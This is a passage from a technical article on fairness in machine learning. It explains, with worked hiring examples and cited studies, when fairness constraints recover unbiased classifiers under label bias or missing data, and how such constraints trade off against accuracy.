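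Organisations that buy their models are the most likely to depend on such corrections. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, using a system that predicts which students will finish their programmes. Advisers contact students who are predicted not to finish. The corrections moved mistakes from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' implementations used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. The fault is in those implementations, not in group thresholds themselves, but a college that sees only a fairness score on a dashboard could easily miss it.

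### People near the threshold

Some corrections change only the decisions the model is least certain about. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, justify this with a simple account of prejudice, in which a decision-maker first judges a person's merit, then adds or subtracts a fixed amount according to their group. That adjustment would change the outcome only for people whose merit is close to the cut-off.

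Their method therefore ignores the model's decision for anyone with a score between $0.5-w$ and $0.5+w$, accepting members of the disadvantaged group and rejecting everyone else. This is equivalent to using a threshold of $0.5-w$ for group B and $0.5+w$ for group A. In the worked example, any $w$ from 0.1 to just under 0.3 gives the right decisions. At 0.3, the band would include group A's strong applicants, and the employer would reject all of them.

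With $w = 0.1$, an applicant from group B with a score of 0.42 gets the job and one from group A with 0.58 does not. That is justified if the scores understate group B's chances by enough. If the scores are accurate, the employer has turned away the better candidate because of that candidate's group. Kamiran and colleagues suggest setting the width of the band using a dataset free of discrimination or an expert's judgement, so the method needs the same outside evidence as other corrections. One of their variants also compares each person with similar cases before changing the decision. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes using the band both to reduce gaps between groups and to make decisions about similar people more consistent.

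A model can also leave uncertain cases to a human. Suppose the penalty for a referral is $\delta$ times the penalty for a mistake. The rule with the lowest expected penalty refers everyone whose chance of success lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, because either answer would be wrong with a probability above $\delta$. Sharma and Deshpande prove that if this rule satisfies equal opportunity on the true distribution and the bias is within certain limits, the most accurate equal opportunity classifier on the biased records makes the same decisions as the rule for everyone outside the band. It may be wrong about the people inside. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) shows how to control the share of people referred, using a separate band around each group's threshold.

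Referral helps only if the human judges better than the model. With $\delta = 0.3$ and the uncorrected scores from the worked example, the employer would refer all 500 of group B's strong applicants and nobody else. If the reviewers were the managers who mislabelled half of group B's successes, they would probably reject about 200 of the 400 who would have succeeded.

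## When does a fairness constraint recover the unbiased classifier?

In the worked example, an engineer could require equal opportunity or demographic parity on the managers' biased records and get the right decisions without knowing how many labels were wrong. This does not always work. Blum and Stangl proved when equal opportunity works in their model, where some of group B's members are missing from the data and managers label some of its successes as failures.

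The "ideal rule" is the Bayes optimal classifier for the desired distribution. In the worked example, it accepts everyone with a strong record and nobody else.

### The conditions of the theorem

Blum and Stangl assume that:

- the ideal rule accepts the same share of each group;
- its answer is wrong with the same probability $\eta$, below one half, for everyone, whatever their group and features;
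- the bias affects only group B, and the chance of a missing record or a wrong label depends on a person's true outcome but not on their features;
- the classifier may use group membership, and the engineer has unlimited data.

The first two assumptions imply equal base rates. Let $r$ be group B's share of the population. As before, $\beta_{pos}$ and $\beta_{neg}$ are the chances that a true success and a true failure in group B stay in the data, and $\nu$ is the share of the remaining successes that managers mislabel. Of all the rules that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased records, the ideal rule makes the fewest recorded mistakes if

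$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_{pos}(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_{neg}\big] > 0$$

and

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_{neg} - \eta\beta_{pos}(1-2\nu)\big] > 0.$$

Both inequalities pool the two groups. The first holds when recorded successes outnumber recorded failures among everyone the ideal rule accepts, and the second when recorded failures outnumber recorded successes among everyone it rejects. Group B's own records can show the opposite majority, as long as group A's records outweigh them.

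In the worked example, $r = 0.25$ and $\eta = 0.2$. If managers mislabel half of group B's successes and nobody is missing, the left-hand sides are 0.40 and 0.65, so both inequalities hold. These are the recorded mistakes of the rules that matter:

| Rule | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong applicants from both groups (ideal) | 600 | 350 | 950 |
| Reject everyone | 1,500 | 250 | 1,750 |
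| Accept everyone | 1,500 | 750 | 2,250 |
| Accept only group A's strong applicants | 600 | 250 | 850 |

Ordinary training produces the rule in the last row because it has the lowest total. Equal opportunity excludes that rule, since its true positive rate is 0.8 in group A and 0 in group B. Under the constraint, a classifier that rejects all of group B must reject all of group A too. Rejecting both groups avoids 100 recorded mistakes in group B but adds 900 in group A.

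### Why only two other rules can compete

A constraint can fail to recover the ideal rule either because that rule violates the constraint on the biased records or because another rule satisfies it with fewer recorded mistakes.

Equal opportunity avoids the first failure because mislabelling or losing the same share of strong and weak successes leaves the true positive rate unchanged.

As for the second failure, any other rule must reject some strong applicants, accept some weak ones, or both. A rule that does both within one group makes more recorded mistakes than it needs to. Suppose a rule rejects 100 strong applicants from group B and accepts 400 weak ones, and each set contains 40 recorded successes. Reversing both decisions leaves the true positive rate unchanged but removes 300 recorded mistakes, because the 400 weak applicants include 360 recorded failures and the 100 strong ones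 include only 60.

The best rule therefore departs from the ideal one in only one direction within each group. Equal opportunity requires the direction and proportion to be the same in both groups, so the rule either rejects some fraction of the strong applicants in each group or accepts some fraction of the weak ones in each. Its recorded mistakes change linearly with that fraction, so they are fewest at one end of the fraction's range, where the rule is the ideal one, rejects everyone, or accepts everyone. The first inequality is the condition for the ideal rule to beat rejecting everyone, and the second is the condition for it to beat accepting everyone. Sharma and Deshpande confirm by a different proof, based on group thresholds, that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

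### How much bias is too much?

With label bias alone, the second inequality always holds and the first simplifies to

$$2r\nu(1-\eta) < 1-2\eta.$$

In the worked example this condition is $0.4\nu < 0.6$, which holds for every possible $\nu$. Ordinary training gives wrong decisions once managers mislabel more than 37.5% of group B's successes, but training under the constraint still gives the right ones even if they mislabel 99%. Blum and Stangl give a more general result for their combined model. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and $\eta$ is below one third, equal opportunity works however many people are missing or mislabelled, as long as no category of records is lost entirely.

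The constraint fails when group B is large and the features are only weakly informative. Suppose each group has 2,000 applicants, half of them strong, and that 60% of strong applicants and 40% of weak ones would succeed. Then $r = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.4$. If managers mislabel 90% of group B's successes, the left-hand side of the first inequality is −0.34. The ideal rule makes 1,780 recorded mistakes, while rejecting everyone makes 1,100. The employer therefore hires nobody, which satisfies equal opportunity but is easy to notice.

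### Equalized odds and demographic parity

Other criteria can exclude the ideal rule before mistakes are compared. The table shows the ideal rule's results on the records when managers mislabel half of group B's successes, and when four-fifths of those successes are missing instead.

| Rate measured on the records | Group A | Group B, label bias | Group B, missing successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
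| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Selection rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Equalized odds excludes the ideal rule under label bias because successes mislabelled as failures raise the rule's measured false positive rate in group B. If successes are missing from the data instead, the rule's false positive and false negative rates both match across groups. Blum and Stangl prove that equalized odds then recovers the ideal rule under the same condition as equal opportunity.

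Demographic parity does the reverse in these examples. Mislabelling does not change who is in the data, so the ideal rule still selects half of each group. But when successes are missing, only 180 of the 600 people left in group B have strong records. To select half of them, the classifier accepts all 180 and another 120 with weak records. Among the real applicants, this rule accepts all 500 of group B's strong applicants and about 143 of its 500 weak ones, so it selects 64% of group B and 50% of group A.

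Blum and Stangl's claim that demographic parity is inadequate in all their bias models is too broad. Their counterexample involves missing positive examples, and they give no counterexample for label bias alone. Sharma and Deshpande later derived the exact conditions under which demographic parity recovers the unbiased classifier. With label bias alone, these reduce to the same inequalities as for equal opportunity.

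Their conditions also seem to let demographic parity succeed when people are missing. The papers appear to disagree on this because they measure the selection rate on different people. Blum and Stangl use those who remain in the data, while the proof by Sharma and Deshpande uses the original population. An employer with a full list of applicants could measure the rate on the original population, even without knowing how the missing people would have performed. On that list, the ideal rule selects half of each group, and in the worked example it makes fewer recorded mistakes than any other rule that satisfies demographic parity there.

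### Reweighting when both biases occur

Reweighting can also recover the ideal rule. Blum and Stangl consider a version that counts group B's recorded successes more heavily until the ratio of successes to failures matches group A's. If four-fifths of the successes are missing, the weight is 5, as in the earlier example. If managers instead mislabel half of the successes as failures, the weight is 3. Successes then count as 600 against 300 failures among strong applicants, and as 150 against 450 among weak ones, so the rule correctly accepts the strong applicants and rejects the weak ones.

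The method can fail when the two biases cancel out in the totals. In a case from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of each group would succeed and the features predict success perfectly. Of 1,000 people in group B, 250 are strong applicants who would all succeed and 750 are weak applicants who would all fail. Two-thirds of the failures are missing from the records, and managers mislabel half the successes as failures. The records then show 125 successes among 500 people, or 25%, the same rate as in group A, so the engineer sees nothing to correct and every weight is 1. But the records still show the strong applicants as 125 successes and 125 failures.

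Reweighting fails if managers mislabel slightly more of the successes. At 60%, the weights raise the strong applicants' 100 recorded successes to about 133, which is still fewer than their 150 recorded failures, so the classifier rejects all of group B, including 250 people who were certain to succeed. Equal opportunity still recovers the ideal rule if group B is a quarter of the population. Equalized odds and demographic parity do not, because the ideal rule violates both on these records.

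### Matching the remedy to the bias

Favier and colleagues also conclude that the right remedy depends on the bias, but they look at predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. Label bias doesn't change anyone's features, so a model's average prediction for each group is the same on biased and unbiased data. Reducing the gap between the groups' averages therefore makes sense if their true base rates are equal.

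This link fails when successes are missing from the records. A model that predicted every applicant's true chance of success would average 38% for group B and 50% for group A on these records, because too few of group B's strong applicants remain. Forcing this gap to zero would move its predictions away from the true chances.

Favier and colleagues use this result to explain simulations that Wick, Tristan and colleagues published in 2019. A model that reduced the gap on its own biased training data overcorrected as more people were missing from that data. Another model reduced the gap on a separate, unbiased sample without labels, and its performance held steady. In the hiring example, the full list of applicants serves as that unbiased sample.

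Reweighting can correct a classifier's decisions for label bias without correcting its probability estimates. Favier and colleagues argue that Kamiran and Calders's weights suit data with missing people and not label bias, whereas Blum and Stangl prove that their similar weights work for label bias too. Both are right, but about different goals. With the weight of 3 above, strong applicants in group B get an estimated success rate of 67% instead of 80%, and weak ones get 25% instead of 20%. A bank that sets interest rates from these estimates would get the rates wrong, but an employer who only needs to know whether each applicant's success rate is above or below one half would still decide correctly.

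The type of bias is only a guide to which remedy will work. Favier and colleagues tested five approaches on synthetic data with equal base rates. As they expected, adversarial training did best under label bias and overshot when people were missing from the data. But reweighting did worse than expected even when people were missing, the case it should suit. They suspect the random forest they trained responds weakly to weights.

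Choosing a remedy this way requires knowing which bias is present. The data can help if we are willing to assume that people with the same features have the same true chance of success in both groups. Favier and colleagues give an invented dataset with these recorded success rates:

| Degree | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0% | 0% |
| Master's | 75% | 50% |
| Doctorate | 100% | 67% |

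The women's success rate is two-thirds of the men's at every level, which is what we would see if someone mislabelled a third of the women's successes as failures. People missing from the data cannot explain this pattern alone, because their absence would multiply the odds of success by the same factor at every level. A factor of one-third would turn the men's odds of 3 to 1 into the women's even odds, but it would not turn the men's certain success into the women's odds of 2 to 1.

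Under that assumption, leaving sex out of the model is a reasonable remedy, even though it has worked poorly elsewhere. Pooling men and women gives recorded success rates of 70% for a master's degree and 90% for a doctorate, so the classifier accepts people with either degree. Leaving sex out works for the same reason that pooling the groups did in the worked example.

### When some applicants are close calls

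The assumption of a uniform $\eta$ is hard to believe, because it means that everyone the ideal rule accepts has exactly the same chance of success. Sharma and Deshpande relax it by requiring only that the chance be at least $1-\delta$ for everyone the ideal rule accepts and at most $\delta$ for everyone it rejects, with $\delta$ below one half. If the ideal rule still satisfies equal opportunity on the true data, the same two inequalities, with $\delta$ in place of $\eta$, are enough for recovery.

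The constraint rarely puts each group's cut-off at exactly one half, but any cut-off between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ works equally well because no applicants fall in that gap. The theorem therefore depends on there being no close calls. Real applicants include many close calls, and the constrained classifier may decide those wrongly. The earlier result on referring uncertain cases to a human excludes them from its guarantee.

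Another result from Sharma and Deshpande drops the assumption about chances and covers any family of rules, such as short decision trees. It requires instead that the best rule in the family stay the best after small changes, of up to $\epsilon$, to people's chances of success. It tolerates much less bias, however. If nobody is missing, the result allows mislabelling up to $\epsilon/r$, which is 20% for $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $r = 0.25$. If people are missing, successes and failures must survive at rates within 5% of each other, so the result doesn't cover the missing successes in the worked example.

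Bias can also build up when an organisation processes the same records repeatedly. Sharma and Deshpande show that several rounds of bias are equivalent to a single round that still ranks group B's members correctly. But the constraint may no longer find the right cut-off. Suppose group B is half the population, $\eta$ is 0.2, and each yearly review mislabels half of the group's successes that are still labelled correctly. After one review, 50% of the successes have the wrong label and equal opportunity still recovers the ideal rule. After two, the share is 75% and the ideal rule only ties with rejecting everyone on the biased data. After three, rejecting everyone does better on that data than the ideal rule.

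### How much data does recovery take?

The theorem assumes unlimited data. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested how much data is enough. They generated applicants with three features, made group B 20% of the population, and deleted varying shares of that group's positive examples. They trained a seven-parameter logistic regression under equalized odds, a constraint that should correct this bias, and measured how often its predictions matched those of the ideal rule on unbiased test data.

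| Training examples | Average agreement with the ideal rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 examples and 90% of group B's successes deleted, agreement within group B was only about 64%. With 3,000 examples, the constraint did worse than ordinary training unless more than about a fifth of the successes were missing. Akpinar and colleagues point out that many real applications have small datasets and modest bias, which is where the constraint helped least. Adjusting a finished model's thresholds gave similar results.

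These figures are probably pessimistic for many uses. In the simulation, $\eta$ was 0.4, so even the ideal rule misclassified 40% of applicants, and learning from such noisy outcomes takes a lot of data. On the other hand, many models in use have far more than seven parameters.

The same tests also covered cases outside the theorem's assumptions. The constrained model diverged from the ideal rule when one group's labels were noisier than the other's, as expected, since equalized odds excludes the ideal rule in that case. Akpinar and colleagues did not test equal opportunity, so this result is not evidence against it. When they deleted 99% of group B at random, regardless of outcome, agreement within the group fell to 69%, since no fairness criterion can make up for having almost no data on a group.

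### What breaks when base rates differ

A fairness constraint can recover the ideal rule only if that rule satisfies the constraint, which, as *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) also notes, it may not do even on the true distribution. If the ideal rule accepts a share $p$ of a group and its errors are uniform, its true positive rate there is

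$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,p}{(1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p)}.$$

This rate depends on $p$. In the version of the worked example where bad schools leave group B with 200 strong applicants and 800 weak ones, the rate is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so equal opportunity excludes the ideal rule however accurate the records are.

If those records are accurate, the best rule that satisfies the constraint leaves group A's decisions unchanged and accepts 480 of group B's weak applicants, of whom 384 would fail. If managers also mislabel half of group B's successes, accepting its weak applicants adds even more errors according to the records. The constrained classifier then lowers group A's true positive rate instead, by rejecting about 560 of that group's 1,500 strong applicants at random. Measured against the true outcomes, it makes about 1,140 mistakes. Without the constraint, a classifier trained on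 the same biased records would reject all of group B and make fewer mistakes, 920.

In simulations by Akpinar and colleagues, the ideal rule accepted 80% of group A and 50% of group B, and 40% of group B's successes were missing. The model trained under equalized odds agreed with the ideal rule on 42% of group B, less than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Equal base rates are not sufficient either. In an earlier example, a quarter of one group had a 95% chance of success and the rest had a 35% chance. Half of that group would succeed, as in group A, but the ideal rule's true positive rate is 0.475 in that group and 0.8 in group A. An engineer who relies on the theorem needs evidence that the features predict success equally well in both groups, which is harder to get than a base rate.

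### Deliberately corrupted records

All these results assume that the bias follows a simple pattern. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) considers the opposite extreme, an adversary who knows the learning method and the true distribution and can replace a randomly chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the records with anything. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, there are problems where no learning method can avoid extra unfairness, however much data it receives and whether it corrects the data, the training or the decisions. The adversary can even make the classifier as accurate as possible and still unfair, so an engineer who checks only accuracy would miss the unfairness.

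Malicious changes to the training data can distort selection rates most in small groups. Suppose group B supplies 500 of 10,000 records. An adversary who controls 1% of the data can turn about 100 records into false members of group B, which would then make up about a sixth of the group. The group's apparent selection rate can shift by at most 17 percentage points, according to a bound in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023). For a group that supplies a quarter of the records, the limit is 4 points.

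Blum and colleagues also found a partial defence, which is to let the classifier decide a random fraction of cases by a weighted coin toss instead of its usual rule. This makes the constraint easier to satisfy without changing the whole rule. For demographic parity, the accuracy lost to the adversary is then proportional to $\alpha$, which is no worse than without a fairness constraint. For equal opportunity, the loss can grow like $\sqrt{\alpha}$, which is much larger when $\alpha$ is small. For equalized odds, the loss stays large on some distributions however small $\alpha$ becomes.

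Equal opportunity is therefore the safest of the three criteria against the bias in the 2019 theorem, but demographic parity is safer against an adversary. Real managers fall somewhere between these cases, because they don't plan their mistakes to defeat a learning algorithm, but their prejudice is unlikely to be uniform. In the earlier case, mislabelling successes only among group B's strong applicants was enough to make equal opportunity select the wrong people.

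## Does reducing bias make a model less accurate?

The answer depends on the labels used to measure accuracy. Suppose again that managers have mislabelled half of group B's successes as failures. Ordinary training produces a rule that accepts strong applicants only from group A, while training with an equal opportunity constraint produces one that accepts strong applicants from both groups.

| Training | Accuracy on the managers' records | Accuracy on the true outcomes |
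|---|---|---|
| Without a constraint | 78.75% | 72.5% |
| With equal opportunity | 76.25% | 80% |

An engineer who tests both rules on the records will conclude that the fairer rule is 2.5 percentage points less accurate, but it is 7.5 points more accurate on the true outcomes. The rules disagree only about group B's 500 strong applicants. Managers recorded 300 of them as failures, but only 100 would fail.

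If the records were accurate, the 2.5-point loss in accuracy would be real. But the engineer cannot tell from the loss whether the records are accurate, because of the identification problem described earlier.

The reason for imposing the criterion also matters, and Favier and colleagues distinguish two. If a law or policy requires the criterion, the engineer wants as much accuracy as the requirement allows, and should expect some loss because a constraint leaves fewer rules to choose from. If the criterion is meant to undo bias, the goal is accuracy on the desired distribution, so a loss of accuracy on the biased records does not mean the model has failed.

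### When one group is harder to judge

A trade-off can arise even if every label is correct. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, trace it to features that are less informative about a disadvantaged group. They measure how well the features separate a group's successes from its failures with a quantity called Chernoff information:

$$C(P_0,P_1) = -\min_{0<u<1} \log \sum_x P_0(x)^{1-u} P_1(x)^{u}.$$

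$P_0(x)$ is the share of the group's failures that have features $x$, and $P_1(x)$ is the share of its successes that do. If the two distributions are identical, the sum is 1 and $C$ is zero. $C$ grows as they overlap less. When successes and failures are equally common, the best classifier's error is at most $e^{-C}$.

Their example uses exam scores with a standard deviation of 1. Successes average 4 in both groups, but failures average 0 in the advantaged group ($C = 2$) and 1 in the disadvantaged group ($C = 1.125$). The most accurate cut-off is halfway between the two averages, at 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. These cut-offs reject 2.3% of the advantaged group's successes and 6.7% of the disadvantaged group's, which violates equal opportunity.

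There are two simple ways to close this gap:

- Lower the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2. The rule then misses only 2.3% of its successes but accepts 15.9% of its failures, and the group's error rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.
- Raise the advantaged group's cut-off to 2.5. That group's error rises from 2.3% to 3.7%, and nobody in the disadvantaged group benefits.

Dutta and colleagues prove that when separability differs, closing the gap always makes the rule worse for at least one group, as measured by bounds on the error rates. The error rates themselves can behave differently. In the worked example, mislabelling half of group B's successes lowers its separability from 0.22 to 0.09. But if we give recorded successes and failures equal weight, as the theorem assumes, the most accurate rule still accepts strong applicants from both groups, with a true positive rate of 0.8 in each.

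Better information can reduce the trade-off. Dutta and colleagues show that a new feature improves separability exactly when it helps predict the label better than the existing features alone. Suppose the disadvantaged group takes a second test, on which failures average 1 and successes average 2. The rule that misses 2.3% of successes then has an error of 7.3% instead of 9.1%. In practice, the extra information could come from interviewing someone before a model rejects them or examining a patient more closely.

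### What the ideal distribution proves

A second theorem is more surprising. Take the fair rule that lowers the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2. Dutta and colleagues prove that an ideal distribution always exists on which such a rule is both fair and as accurate as possible. They construct it by keeping the successes as they are and replacing the distribution of failures with

$$\tilde{P}_0(x) \propto P_0(x)^{1-w} P_1(x)^{w}.$$

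With $w = -1/3$, the average score of the disadvantaged group's failures falls from 1 to 0, the same as in the advantaged group. A cut-off of 2 is then halfway between the average scores of failures and successes, and the error is 2.3%.

The theorem shows that there are distributions on which fairness and accuracy do not conflict, but not that the model should have learned from the one it constructs. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that other distributions could meet their conditions, and suggest choosing one close to the observed data. That choice is mathematically convenient, but it gives no evidence of what an unbiased world would look like.

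The answer also depends on the fairness criterion. In the exam example, the original cut-offs of 2 and 2.5 each select half of their group, so they already satisfy demographic parity. Someone who wanted demographic parity could therefore call the observed distribution ideal and change nothing, while someone who wanted equal opportunity would choose a different ideal distribution, in which the disadvantaged group's failures score a point lower.

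Dutta and colleagues assume that without bias, every group would be at least as easy to judge as the easiest group is now. This assumption is plausible where a group's records are poor, but it needs evidence in each case. If the existing scores and labels are accurate, an employer who adopts the lower cut-off will still hire 15.9% of the people who would fail.

### Experiments with known true labels

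Researchers can measure accuracy on true outcomes only if they know those outcomes, so in *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan added the bias to their data themselves. Some of the data were entirely artificial, with true outcomes unrelated to group. The rest came from the COMPAS records. For these, they treated recorded reoffending as the truth and built a version of the test data in which both groups reoffended equally often. They compared an ordinary classifier with three fairness methods, running each experiment ten times.

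When researchers scored the classifiers on the biased labels, the fairer ones sometimes did worse than the ordinary classifier. On the true labels, the fairer ones did better, and their advantage grew as the researchers made more labels wrong.

This result depended on the groups having equal reoffending rates. When Wick and colleagues kept the difference in rates, the fairness methods reduced accuracy on the true labels when label bias was low and improved it only when the bias was large enough. Wrongly treating the rates as equal still improves accuracy if the biased labels are even further from the truth.

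They also tested missing successes, with label bias fixed at 20%. Reducing the gap on a separate, unlabelled sample avoided overcorrection. A model trained this way was also more accurate than the ordinary classifier when scored against the biased labels, so these labels do not always hide the benefit of a correction.

One objection is that these experiments are circular, because if the true outcomes are equal across groups, a rule with unequal selection rates must be wrong somewhere. Wick and colleagues reply that a fair rule can still be inaccurate. In the worked example, rejecting everyone satisfies demographic parity but is right only half the time. The experiments therefore test whether the methods find an accurate rule among the fair ones. The NeurIPS conference accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers were dissatisfied with its experiments (NeurIPS, 2019).

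Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, ran a broader test on real student records. They used a school dataset of 649 students and two online courses with 7,040 and 7,632, chosen because men and women passed at similar rates. They treated these records as the truth and then distorted them in one of four ways:

- subtracting marks from one group, which turned some of its passes into failures;
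- removing members of that group at random;
- removing mostly its low scorers;
- removing its successes together with the other group's failures.

Researchers tested eight methods that correct the data or adjust a finished model, each with three types of model. They found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the undistorted test data. Because they selected datasets in which the groups had nearly equal pass rates, this result does not show what happens when those rates really differ.

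Legast and colleagues also found that the measurements an engineer can trust depend on the type of bias in the test data. Wrong labels distorted accuracy and equalized odds but not the gap in selection rates, which does not depend on labels. The absence of some people from the data distorted all five measures the researchers tried, though usually by less. For example, when low scorers from the disadvantaged group were missing, the remaining members looked unusually strong, and the models appeared fairer than they were.

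### Bias from real people

Artificial errors follow whatever pattern the researcher chose, while real prejudice may be less regular. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, therefore used bias from people's guesses. Their dataset of 856 students, mentioned earlier, contains both actual exam results and labels based on those guesses.

Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, describes how the researchers made the dataset. Each participant saw profiles of eight students, with facts such as study time and alcohol consumption and a boy's or girl's name, and ranked the students by expected grade. Some participants first saw material suggesting that boys do badly at school, such as two boys with low grades and a girl with a high one. The researchers labelled the two lowest-ranked students in each set as failing and the two highest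 as passing, and kept the actual results for the other four.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 428 | 428 |
| Passed the exam | 84% | 81% |
| Labelled as passing | 76% | 58% |
| Passed but labelled as failing | 54 | 105 |
| Failed but labelled as passing | 17 | 7 |

The guesses widened the gap in pass rates from about 3.5 percentage points to 18. The errors depended on study time as well as sex. Students who studied for less than two hours made up 272 of the 856 students, but 94 of the 159 who passed and received a failing label. This violates the recovery theorem's assumption that mislabelling does not depend on a person's features.

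Lenders trained four fairness methods on the human labels, aiming for demographic parity, and tested them against both those labels and the students' actual exam results. Massaging and the randomised method of Agarwal and colleagues looked effective on the human labels. On the exam results, they narrowed the gap between boys and girls but were less accurate than a model with no correction. Lenders calls this "window dressing", because equal pass rates do not guarantee that the right students pass. Situation testing, which looks for discrimination by comparing each person with similar people, did better, especially with logistic regression.

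*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods on the same data, applying each at various strengths to a neural network and averaging the results over five random splits. Fairer models were less accurate on the human labels but more accurate on the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the human labels did worse on the actual results.

The two studies disagree about whether greater fairness raised true accuracy. They used different models and settings, and the dataset is small. In the Lenders study, each of the ten test sets had about 86 students, so a single student changed the accuracy on one set by more than a percentage point. Neither study is strong evidence about which method is best. They agree, however, that a method's score on biased labels is a poor predictor of its performance on actual results.

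The exam results may also be biased. Every student took the exam, so the labels record how each performed that day, but some families could afford private lessons. A researcher who wanted to correct for this unequal preparation would need a different desired distribution.

### Costs when the labels are right

If base rates differ and the records are accurate, a fairness constraint can reduce accuracy. In the version of the worked example where bad schools leave only 200 of group B's 1,000 applicants with strong records, the most accurate rule is right 80% of the time. With the same features, the best accuracy any training method can reach is 75.5% under demographic parity and 72.8% under equal opportunity.

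Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) separate such limits from the faults of particular models in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*. They estimate the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach on a given distribution while meeting a fairness constraint, even with unlimited data and computing power. Aleatoric discrimination is the loss of accuracy that comes from the distribution. Epistemic discrimination is the gap between a model's accuracy and that limit. If a method achieved demographic parity with 73% accuracy in the example above, a better method could recover at most 2.5 points. Recovering the other 4.5 points would require better features or a change in the applicants' circumstances.

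On standard datasets such as Adult and COMPAS, Wang and colleagues found that the best existing methods already come close to the limit. They cite a survey that counted nearly 400 methods, and argue that testing more of them on these datasets brings diminishing returns. Missing values are a bigger problem. When one group's records had more gaps than another's, the limit worsened and the methods became much less effective. Like the exam example, this is a reason to collect better information rather than design another algorithm.

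The limit on a fair rule's accuracy applies only to the distribution used to calculate it. When half of group B's successes are mislabelled, no rule that satisfies equal opportunity can be more than 76.25% accurate on the records. The rule that reaches this limit is 80% accurate on the true outcomes.

Defrance and colleagues also tested census data, which they consider free of label bias though not of other biases. One task was to predict whether people had public health insurance, using 1.1 million records. An ordinary model was right 78.8% of the time. Using separate thresholds brought every sex, age and racial group's selection rate to within 10% of the average and lowered accuracy to 77.5%.

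The choice of method can affect accuracy more than the fairness constraint does. Defrance and colleagues also measured how often a model scored someone with a positive label above someone with a negative one. This figure was 81.2% without any correction, and it stayed there with one penalty applied during training, under every limit they tried on the gap in average scores. The fair representations of Zemel and colleagues reduced it to 63.0%. A large loss of accuracy may therefore result from a poor choice of method, and does not prove that fairness requires such a loss.

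### Does one group gain at another's expense?

Overall accuracy does not show which groups gain and which lose. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined each group separately to see whether one group's gains came with another's losses. They tested eight bias-reduction methods on 44 tasks built from five datasets and four types of model.

They mostly found one. The table gives the share of tasks with a large change, from the least affected method to the most affected:

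| Group and change | Selection rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group, large increase | 37.5% to 84.4% | 21.9% to 87.5% |
| Advantaged group, large decrease | 31.3% to 62.5% | 25.0% to 62.5% |

Larger improvements in fairness came with larger gains for the disadvantaged group and larger losses for the advantaged one. This is still better than the "levelling down" that earlier studies had found in image and text tasks, in which the advantaged group loses and nobody gains.

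Reducing bias need not harm the advantaged group. In the worked example with label bias, equal opportunity leads the employer to accept 500 more people from group B and no fewer from group A. But this assumes that the employer can hire everyone it accepts. If it had only 1,500 places and shared them in proportion to the number of strong applicants, group A would get 1,125 and group B 375. The employer would still hire 1,200 people who succeed, so it would lose nothing, but 375 fewer people from group A would get jobs.

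Chen and colleagues also tried applying a leading method only to the disadvantaged group, leaving everyone else's predictions unchanged. The disadvantaged group still gained, the advantaged group lost nothing, and accuracy was similar to when the method was applied to everyone. The overall selection rate was only 0.01 higher on average. The approach is promising where an organisation can make a few more positive decisions, but not where the number of places is fixed. It also treats people differently according to their group, which raises the legal problems described earlier.

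These results also use recorded labels. If the records understate the disadvantaged group's successes, some of the advantaged group's apparent loss may be the removal of an unfair benefit.

### Reliance on a few datasets

Three of the five datasets in the zero-sum study were Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, which dominate research on fairness. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, point out that these datasets have artificial prediction tasks, noisy data and serious coding mistakes. A method that does well on them may be exploiting their quirks.

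Simson and colleagues therefore assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets ranging from 118 to more than 3.2 million records. Combining each dataset with different protected attributes gave 136 test cases. They ran seven fairness methods and an uncorrected logistic regression on five random splits of every case, producing 5,440 models.

Many corrections changed the measures of fairness and performance by no more than 0.01. When the changes were larger, fairness usually improved and performance fell. Fair representations, adversarial training and the grid version of constrained learning tended to rank well, but their ranks varied greatly between cases, and no method was consistently best. Fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

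To find out why, Simson and colleagues trained further models to predict each method's results from the dataset's characteristics. For equalized odds, one influential characteristic across all the methods was how well the other features predicted the protected attribute. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. A ranking from a few familiar datasets may not carry over to new data, so engineers should test several methods on data like their own.

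FairGround covers many more situations than earlier comparisons, but nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States. It also measures performance against recorded labels, so its results cannot separate real losses in performance from drops that occur because a model stops reproducing bias in those labels.

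## Does the correction hold when the population changes?

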